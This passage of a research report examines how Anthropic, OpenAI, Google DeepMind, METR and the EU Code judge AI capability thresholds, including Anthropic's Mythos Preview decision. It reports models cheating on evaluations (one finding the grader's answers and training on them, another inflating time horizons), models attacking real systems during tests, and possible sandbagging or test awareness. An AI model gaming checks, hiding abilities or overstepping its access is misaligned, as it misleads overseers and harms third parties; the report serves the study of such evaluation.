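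|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's searches for zero-days | People chose the program, the agent found the flaw | Tools, for memory errors | Hundreds of serious flaws |
| OpenAI's mathematics | People | A proof checker or an expert's reading | Solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems |
| Princeton research projects | People chose the question, the agent chose the approach | The original authors' judgement | 2 and 1 out of 6 |
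| METR's evaluation design | The agent | METR researchers' judgement | No useful designs |

When a program can check answers, developers can automatically reward a model for correct ones during training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where this is easy, and warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Automatic checks also help during a run, because an agent that can test an intermediate result can find out that an approach has failed. The Princeton agent had no such test for whether its hypothesis was worth pursuing.

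Checking results after a run lets people keep the successes and ignore the failures. About 45% of OpenAI's mathematics papers came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (2026), a group that works on formal proofs. Suppose an agent wrote 4,000 research papers, of which 9% were good. If a specialist needed a day to judge each one, finding the good papers would take about 17 working years. A 9% success rate is therefore much more useful in mathematics than in a field where only an expert can recognise success.

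The same applied to Anthropic's zero-day searches, where tools confirmed the memory errors but people had to review the other findings.

But checkability doesn't fully explain how well agents perform. Programmers can test and time the code that runs a trained model, yet OpenAI's agents failed most of the tasks involving it. The agents in *Open-Endedness Bench* had results they could measure and still claimed improvements that weren't real. A check helps only if the agent or someone else uses it. Hall and Myers also found that models can design good studies, although no program can certify a study design.

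Software tests can also miss much of what makes work good. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent's changes to open-source software did much better on automated tests than in an overall judgement. A mathematical proof is unusual because passing the check is nearly all that is required of it.

The difference in models is another possible explanation. OpenAI produced its mathematics results with an unreleased model, while the Princeton experiment used publicly available models from earlier in the year. Running the unreleased model on a shadow evaluation would help separate the two explanations. If it also scored 1 or 2 out of 6, the lack of a checkable answer would be the more likely reason for the Princeton failures.

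## How safety frameworks decide that a threshold has been reached

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with capability thresholds. A threshold usually describes something a model could do in the world, such as replacing a company's researchers, and none of the three companies defines one as a test score. People at each company judge whether the available evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold.

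### Anthropic's move away from binary thresholds

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, paired levels of capability with sets of required safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The May 2025 version worked in much the same way. If a model was far enough below the threshold for stronger safeguards, Anthropic could release it under the existing ones. Otherwise it needed the stronger ones first. Its testers therefore cared mainly about whether an evaluation could rule a capability in or out.

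Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but can't promise to follow alone. Anthropic still has to state whether it has crossed each threshold, but most of the work now goes into a risk report every three to six months, in which it argues for its estimate of the overall level of risk.

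Anthropic's policy does not list the tests that will settle whether a threshold has been crossed. The company writes that it can't yet give specific details in advance, and it accepts that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

When a policy has no fixed list of benchmarks, the company can use open-ended evidence more easily, but outsiders find it harder to hold the company to its own rule. If the policy named a test and a score, anyone with the results could check the decision.

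### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic meets the research threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

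Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate. The policy defines this as two years' worth of progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that a model's effective scale grows by a factor of

3 × 3 = 9.

If the scale grows 9-fold in a year, it grows 9² = 81-fold in two, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, because progress also depends on computing power.

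Anthropic has to compare the current rate with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and with the rate it would expect now without such help. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

None of the four thresholds concerns hacking. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its security skills, including the zero-days it had found in real software, but the model's *System Card* (2026) notes that the policy did not require this. Anthropic also reports there that it considers work on real code more informative than CTF-style tests. Open-ended evidence therefore had its clearest effect on a release decision made outside the framework.

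### Why Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was below the threshold

Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy, and the decision on automated research was difficult. The company had a set of structured research tasks, most calibrated by how long a skilled person would need to reach a given score. The tasks included speeding up low-level code for AI chips, forecasting from data, making a language model train faster, teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and writing a compiler.

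| Task and measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human effort for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip code, speed-up | 190× | 399× | 300× is about 40 hours' work |
| Forecasting, error (lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 is about 40 hours' work |
| Model training, speed-up | 34× | 52× | 4× is 4 to 8 hours' work |
| Robot training, score | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 is about 4 hours' work |
| Compiler, tests passed | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% is about 40 hours' work |

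Anthropic had used these tasks only to rule the capability out, because a model that failed them probably lacked something it would need to accelerate research. A model could pass them and still be far from replacing a researcher. Once models passed nearly all of them, the results were little help in judging whether a model had reached the threshold, and Anthropic left them out of its decision.

The scores also depended on the setup. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 sped up the chip code 427×, more than Mythos Preview did with the standard one. A bug had also limited some models to a working memory of 200,000 tokens when they could use a million. Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen on these tasks before. In one, it found the answers that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded the affected runs, and people checked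 the best scores by hand.

The decision was based mainly on staff's daily use of versions of the model over about six weeks. The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially the senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, reached this judgement by talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic considers the judgement informed but concedes that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model did so well on any task defined clearly enough to be a formal test.

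Daily use is open-ended evidence in the sense that people gave the model real and often vague assignments. But nobody fixed the number of attempts or defined success beforehand, so readers can't calculate a failure rate as they can for AISI's simulated attacks.

To give an idea of what staff had seen, Anthropic described three failures:

- The model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user caught four separate errors, some of them after asking for the facts to be checked.
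- Asked a question that a single test could have answered, it first gave the right answer and then confidently switched to the wrong one. It ran the test only when the user asked it to.
- After finishing an optimisation task, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement.

Anthropic found these examples by searching internal reports of problems, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model fails. Its better argument is that several employees had spent months trying to fix such faults, and that it does not expect better prompting or persistent feedback to remove them in general. In the terms of METR's 2024 guidelines, Anthropic is claiming that these bottlenecks are real rather than spurious. This is the right claim to make when ruling out a capability, but outsiders have to take it on trust.

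Anthropic's survey of 18 employees supported the same conclusion. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months' work on the scaffold. Respondents said its weaknesses included judgement, checking its own work and managing vague week-long tasks. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it held no such discussions this time.

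METR (2026) later criticised Anthropic's use of a similar survey in its February risk report. It found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that much of the company's case rested on material the public couldn't see.

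Anthropic also had outside partners test an early version of Mythos Preview on a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer might have needed several days to a week to get as far. Much like the agent in the Princeton study of research papers, the model judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions, but it was also short of time. The task gave clear and fairly quick feedback, so it may have suited AI better than most research does.

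### Measuring the pace of progress

Benchmarks still played a part in the decision. Combined scores from many tests can show how fast a series of models is improving, even if some of the tests are saturated. Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index for this purpose. The index uses a statistical method called item response theory to place about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks on a common scale, so that a model's ability can be estimated from whichever benchmarks it has scores for.

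Anthropic then plotted its best models over time, picked a date at which the trend might have changed and fitted a straight line to each side. The measure of acceleration is

*R* = (slope after the date) / (slope before the date).

With three different dates, *R* came out between 1.86 and 4.3. The range is wide because the lines are based on only a few models and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Even so, the pace of progress may well have doubled. The decision therefore depended heavily on whether AI had caused the acceleration, and Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking it had not caused a doubling.

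First, the researchers who made the main advances said in interviews that they did so without much help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the advances are confidential.

Second, Mythos Preview could not have accelerated its own development, so any speedup from AI would have come from earlier models. This is a fair point about Mythos Preview, but it is weaker as an argument about the threshold, because a feedback loop at the company would matter whichever model had started it.

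The third reason concerned productivity. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI at all. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up progress by less than a factor of two, and that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If progress grows as a fixed power ε of productivity, and "ten times larger" means a 40-fold gain, then

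2 = 40^ε, so ε ≈ 0.19,

and a fourfold gain would raise the rate of progress by a factor of only 4^0.19, or about 1.3. The result depends strongly on ε, which nobody knows well, and the fourfold figure is itself based on employees' impressions.

Anthropic followed up on early reports that the model had made major research contributions by itself, and tended to find that they were overstated. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified.

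Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. This seems reasonable given the evidence Anthropic described. But the structured tests could no longer show whether the model had crossed it, and most of the evidence that replaced them was subjective or confidential.

### METR's assessment and the November decision

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because its best task-based tests were saturated. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes this change to the recent security incidents,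 some of which involved models attacking real systems during tests. So an official risk rating changed because of what agents did in situations that nobody had designed as a test of the threshold.

The published report put the acceleration from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

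METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

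METR published that review in November alongside a broader assessment of the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

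METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. These are its estimates from the capabilities index:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
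| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The threshold of two is well inside the uncertainty, so the index can't show which side of it Anthropic is on. The figure across all developers is lower, which METR suggests could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so an outsider who saw only public models would have underestimated the acceleration.

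METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80% of it. This matters because the policy compares the current rate with the rate Anthropic would expect today without AI's help. If the rate has risen from 1 to 2, and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, progress without AI would now be running at 1.2 times the old rate. The current rate is

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times that, which falls short of a doubling. On METR's central figures, then, Anthropic had roughly doubled its old rate of progress without quite doubling the rate it would have had without AI. The 80% is only a guess, however, and people read the same evidence differently. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that the threshold appears to have been crossed already.

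Readers can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether a conclusion depended on redacted material. It also listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, with forecasts for future models among those withheld. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have produced agreement.

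Anthropic redacted the details because they could help other companies accelerate. Disclosure does carry this risk, and the risk grows with the importance of the evidence. Data that clearly shows how AI speeds up a company's research would be especially useful to a competitor.

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later, it added that this had happened to it before. The November version keeps that admission but drops a statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

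One day before the filing, Anthropic reported that it did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the statement in the filing, which concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

This decision could rest on a forecast because the policy uses the word "expect". Benchmark trends show an acceleration only after research has already sped up, so a company that waited for a conclusive trend would act late. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a judgement based on daily use, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it.

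Several of Anthropic's plans apply once the threshold is met, including more ambitious security research and detailed logging of its AI development, with AI checking the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. If a risk report covers models that cross the threshold, and its redactions would stop a reader from judging the conclusions, Anthropic must also give an almost complete version to at least one outside reviewer. The reviewer, who must have no financial interest in the company, publishes a written opinion and assesses whether the redactions are justified. The public still wouldn't see the underlying evidence but could read an independent assessment of it.

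### What outside evaluators rely on

METR's shorter reviews of individual models also give open-ended tests a limited role. In its pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it knew about earlier models and trends. Anthropic's information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran its own tests over ten business days, including an open-ended task called Sunlight, in which an agent conducts research and writes a report, and a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

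Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, again rated the risk from automated research as low. Anthropic judged the model well below its human researchers and described METR's findings as consistent with that view.

METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2 had improved substantially on verifiable tasks, basing this mainly on the training competition and on what Anthropic had told it. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. These findings date from September, before METR had finished its much deeper assessment of the company. A few weeks with a model can support a judgement about whether it could replace researchers, but the other half of the threshold concerns the pace of the whole company, which no test of a single model can measure.

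### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI gives structured tests a more formal role. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

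OpenAI's framework divides the evidence into two stages. The first consists of "scalable evaluations", automated tests for which OpenAI can set in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. Such a score can start the process but doesn't decide the outcome. "Deep dives", such as work by outside experts or expensive trials with people, then provide further evidence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers both and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

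A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. In system cards from late 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI assessed this with structured tests: CTF challenges, known flaws in real web software and simulated networks. It treated strong results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for High, because the tests leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult.

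Under a strict reading of that rule, good scores alone could never have placed a model at High, but OpenAI was more cautious in practice. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Strong scores were therefore enough to trigger the safeguards without proving the capability. This approach suits the evidence well, because structured tests can show that a model has many of the necessary skills but not how it would perform against a defended target.

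The Critical threshold is further from what those three tests measure. One way a model can reach it is by developing working zero-day exploits in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. Tests built on prepared or known flaws can't directly show that a model can do this. The most direct evidence would come from a search like Anthropic's, which the framework allows as one of its deep dives but doesn't require.

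OpenAI defined High capability in self-improvement as the equivalent of giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. As with Anthropic's threshold, no benchmark measures this directly. In autumn 2026, OpenAI began to publish internal records of how often agents finish the work researchers give them. These records match the definition more closely than a time horizon on graded tasks does.

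### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm. A model reaches one AI research level if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and another if it could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at a comparable cost. These two levels closely resemble the two halves of Anthropic's research threshold.

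Google DeepMind mainly uses early warning evaluations. Each has an alert threshold set below the critical level, so that a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous. A model that triggers the alert gets a closer assessment. The margin between the two levels allows for some of the elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a test finds and the most the model can do. Whether the margin is large enough depends on how much better another team's scaffold might be. Google DeepMind says it tries to give models suitable scaffolds for this reason.

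In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level. The model solved nearly all the hard challenges in an older set but did not solve any in a newer, harder set from start to finish. Google DeepMind dealt with saturation by writing harder structured tasks, whereas Anthropic turned to daily use and real software. New tasks keep the decision easier to explain, but they work only until models solve those too, and whether a model solves them still depends on its scaffold and budget.

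### The EU Code of Practice

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign must set their own measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead.

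Appendix 3, on how signatories test their models, is unusually specific about elicitation. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk that a test understates a model's abilities or that the model deceives the testers, for example by deliberately underperforming. The appendix mentions fine-tuning the model and adjusting the prompts, tools, scaffold and compute used during a run. Elicitation must match what realistic malicious users could achieve and reflect how people are expected to use the model, including with similar scaffolds and tools. Evaluation teams must also have enough compute for long and repeated runs.

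A test with a small token budget and a plain scaffold would therefore be hard to defend under the Code if attackers could easily do better. AISI found that a larger budget raised time horizons six- or sevenfold, which suggests that meeting this requirement can change a test's result.

The Code also requires signatories to include open-ended testing in their evaluations, to understand a risk better and to look for unexpected behaviour, the limits of a model's abilities and emergent properties. This requirement is in the main text of the chapter, not Appendix 3. "Open-ended testing" here is broader than the open-ended runs discussed above, because a person exploring a chatbot without a fixed script could also qualify. The Code doesn't specify how much weight a company should give the results when it decides which tier its model has reached.

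| Framework | Role of structured tasks | Role of open-ended evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | No deciding tests named in advance. Research tasks helped rule out the threshold until they saturated, and combined benchmark scores now track the pace of progress | Daily use was the main reason for the April 2026 decision on research. Real security findings limited a release, but outside the policy |
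| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | Automated tests indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. For High cyber capability, strong scores are necessary but not sufficient, though they can trigger safeguards as a precaution | Allowed as further evidence but not required. The Critical cyber threshold describes real zero-day exploits |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework | Early warning tests with alert thresholds trigger a closer assessment | No separate role specified |
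| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Required, with state-of-the-art elicitation that matches realistic misuse | Required as a way to find unexpected abilities and behaviour, with no set weight in the decision |

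## Arguments over giving open-ended runs a role in thresholds

None of these frameworks settles how much an open-ended run should count. The published arguments are mostly about what a threshold is meant to capture and what a run's success or failure can prove about that.

### Best-case performance and early warning

Kapoor and colleagues make the fullest case for open-ended runs. Testers need a large sample to estimate a model's average performance, but a few well-funded attempts, with a person clearing incidental obstacles, can show its best performance. Thresholds mostly concern best performance, because safeguards have to hold against the people who get the most out of a model.

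Kapoor and colleagues call this finding the "upper bound" of what agents can achieve, but other writers use the term in nearly the opposite sense. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) treat a success as a lower bound, since the model can do at least that much, and an upper bound as a level the model can't exceed. In their terms, a successful open-ended run can raise the lower bound but can't establish an upper one.

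Kapoor and colleagues concede that a best-case success is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter definition, under which a system has a capability only if it would reliably succeed when it tried. By that standard, publishing one app doesn't show that an agent is capable of publishing apps.

Reliability matters more for some dangers than for others. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends considering the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. A criminal might accept a 2% success rate at $50 a run, but the same agent would be useless as a replacement for a researcher.

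Saturation strengthens the case for open-ended runs, because a test that models nearly always pass can't show how much more they could do. METR's David Rein, quoted by Understanding AI, warned about the time horizon of Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Evaluators could write harder structured tasks instead, but this is increasingly expensive.

Kapoor and colleagues also value open-ended runs as early warnings. Something an agent can do only under favourable conditions today may soon be cheap and common, so a demonstration gives companies and governments time to prepare.

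Barnett and Thiergart are sceptical of a different kind of warning, about models that don't exist yet. To anticipate a dangerous ability, a developer has to assume that a weaker "precursor" ability will appear first and that testers will notice it in time. But the two abilities could appear together, or the dangerous one could appear before the next round of tests. Success in an open-ended run is therefore better evidence of how people will soon use similar models than of what the next model will be able to do.

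### Whether structured tests avoid the same problems

The main objection to open-ended runs is that other teams can't repeat them or compare their results. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and don't expect to overcome it fully. They reply that benchmarks miss so much of real work partly because they are standardised.

Benchmarks also compare models less well than their scores suggest. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that a higher score usually indicates a better model but not how much better. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

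σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ the logistic curve. If α is 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those sizes come from the assumed curve. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but change the distances between them.

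Only some thresholds require measuring how much models have improved. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking depends on whether a model can do something, which doesn't require comparing it with other models. Anthropic's threshold for a doubled rate of progress does require measuring the size of improvements. A few open-ended runs can't measure this, and if Lewis is right, benchmark indices do so only by assumption. However, Lewis thinks the choice of curve has little effect on the broad trend. The larger worry is that researchers design new benchmarks to separate current models, so a change in the benchmarks could look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

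Outsiders can't repeat some structured tests either. Epoch AI found that the publicly described benchmarks for biological weapons risk had all saturated quickly, while AI companies disclosed very little about most of their other biological tests.

A further objection, that results depend on the tester's skill and money, applies to structured tests as well as to open-ended runs. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of flaw. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. OpenAI says more generally that claims about capability are only as strong as the elicitation behind them. A weak tester is likely to miss abilities, so the objection weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones.

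Critics worry most about how much freedom developers have to choose their own conclusions. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes this complaint about developers' evaluation reports in general, and asks companies to say what results would change their minds. A developer can more easily avoid saying this if it relies on its staff's impressions than if it sets a pass mark.

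Structured tests leave room for judgement too:

- METR (2026) reports that its time horizons have become more sensitive to the method of analysis as its tasks saturate. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.
- According to OpenAI, METR first measured a horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. It fell to about 6 hours once human reviewers threw out the successes that came from cheating.
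- *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares developers' reports of zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's counts repeated runs of one task, Anthropic's counts tasks with 30 attempts each, and Google's allows between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge.

At 95% confidence, no successes in five independent attempts at a task is compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, while none in 30 is compatible with a rate of up to about 10%. Two reports of zero successes can therefore be very different grounds for reassurance. Readers can account for this because the developers disclosed the number of attempts, but they can't make the same correction to an impression formed over weeks of daily use. The objection about discretion is therefore still stronger against open-ended evidence.

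Open-ended runs on live systems can also harm outsiders, but the incidents of 2026 showed that the danger comes mainly from what the agent can reach. The danger doesn't arise in every test. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) reported no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. The objection is therefore more a reason to restrict agents' access, even though this makes the runs somewhat less realistic, than to ignore their results.

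### Can a success rule a capability in?

Under a middle position, success in an open-ended run counts towards a threshold, but failure doesn't count against it. Barnett and Thiergart give the clearest version of the underlying argument, which they apply to every test based on a model's behaviour. They write that completing a task "conclusively establishes" that a system has the ability, whereas a system that fails might still succeed with better training, prompts or scaffolds.

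Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, has asked for more tests that can show that a serious risk is present, because many existing tests can at best show that one is absent. A successful open-ended run on real software is the kind of evidence it wants.

The word "conclusively" is too strong unless someone has checked the run for cheating and outside help. Barnett and Thiergart themselves warn that ability in one setting may not carry over to another.

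Even a genuine success in an open-ended run proves only what the agent did, and a threshold may require much more. The zero-day exploits that Mythos Preview built would meet only part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. No single run could show that a model has reached Anthropic's research threshold, because that threshold concerns a whole company's research.

The middle position works best for thresholds that describe a specific feat. For broader thresholds, successes in open-ended runs can add to the case that a model is close to the threshold, but people still have to judge how close.

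If open-ended runs can only raise a model's rating, a developer that does more of them is more likely to need expensive safeguards. A developer that wants to avoid those safeguards therefore has a reason not to do the runs, unless its framework requires them or someone else does them.

### What could rule a capability out

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Developers still have to make decisions, and the literature describes several ways to build at least a partial case that a model lacks such a capability.

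A common argument that a model is safe is that it can't do something it would need to do for the dangerous activity. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by the research institute GovAI and the UK's AI institute, sets out this argument for hacking. A developer lists the ways a model could cause harm, derives a test task from each, chooses the test conditions and uses the results to argue that the model lacks the necessary skills. AI Lab Watch quotes a company report that uses similar reasoning to call certain capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges "effective rule-out evaluations", because a model without the skills they test is unlikely to help much with real attacks.

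Once models pass the tests, as they did with Anthropic's research tasks, the developer needs harder ones. METR-style tasks also need human times for comparison. By one published estimate from early 2026, getting two people's times on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work,

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200,

and easily cost over a million dollars. That excludes the cost of designing the tasks.

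By autumn, even that suite would have been too easy to set a useful limit for the best models, whose 50% horizon had reached about a working week. At METR's latest doubling time, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. For a new suite to stay hard enough for a year, its tasks would have to take people 320 hours each, and measuring the human completion times alone would cost over $10 million at the same hourly rate. The tasks would also need to be ready before they became too easy for the models.

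A million dollars would also pay for about 50 projects the size of Carlini's C compiler. Those projects may be better value for finding out whether a model can do something at all. But they wouldn't replace the 50 tasks, because a failed project wouldn't show whether the agent could have succeeded with more help.

Another approach is for evaluators to try harder than any attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle for human misuse of an existing model. Evaluators can take a version without safety training and fine-tune it for the dangerous task. If they still can't produce the harm, less well-equipped attackers probably can't either. The argument fails if someone steals the model, because the thief can fine-tune it too. It is also weak when the attacker is a government whose resources evaluators can't match. Barnett and Thiergart don't think the approach works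 for a misaligned model acting alone, which might use abilities that evaluators hadn't managed to elicit.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) offers statistical certificates that put an upper bound on an agent's chance of finishing a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. The certificates depend on assumptions that the tests don't check, including how results carry over to other settings, and changing those assumptions can greatly alter the number of attempts a certificate covers.

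*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) deals with rare events and proves that if the harmful behaviour is rare enough, no affordable number of independent trials can make a clean result informative. Suppose a model succeeds at something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts. It will get through 100 trials without a success with probability

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A harmless model that can never succeed will produce a clean result, with no successes, every time. But a clean result is only about 1.1 times as likely from the harmless model as from the dangerous one, so it hardly helps to tell them apart.

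All these methods also assume that the model is trying to do well. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks an ability. If so, no purely behavioural test can rule the ability out unless the model cooperates. According to the paper, more elicitation doesn't solve this, though a more discerning evaluator might.

Some evidence on cooperation comes from a test described by OpenAI, in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause developers to remove its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison runs. Its correct answers are therefore only limited evidence of how it would behave if it did not suspect a test.

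Ordinary use can also help to rule out a capability. METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report partly because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field since its release. Ordinary use provides open-ended evidence on a scale no tester could match, and the lack of reports is informative because many users would have had reason to announce such a success. But this evidence isn't available when a developer decides whether to release a model, and it is much weaker evidence about hacking, because attackers have good reason to keep quiet.

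### Published logs and recorded interventions

Several proposals aim to make evidence from open-ended runs good enough to use in decisions. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing agents' logs, which makes it harder for a developer to pick the conclusion it wants but doesn't make the run repeatable. Logs from a search for security flaws could also help attackers.

Recording each human intervention addresses the complaint that nobody can tell how much the agent did by itself. The tester still has to decide which obstacles were incidental, but readers can see that decision and disagree with it. Recording interventions doesn't make runs cheaper or their results easier to compare.

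Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then learn which safety methods work, and independent scientists could join the debate. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which is hard when an evaluator investigates a company and publishes only a verdict. Cotra works at METR but was expressing personal views, mainly about the risk of losing control of AI.

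Full openness is difficult even for its supporters. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that the solution is to give outsiders deep access.

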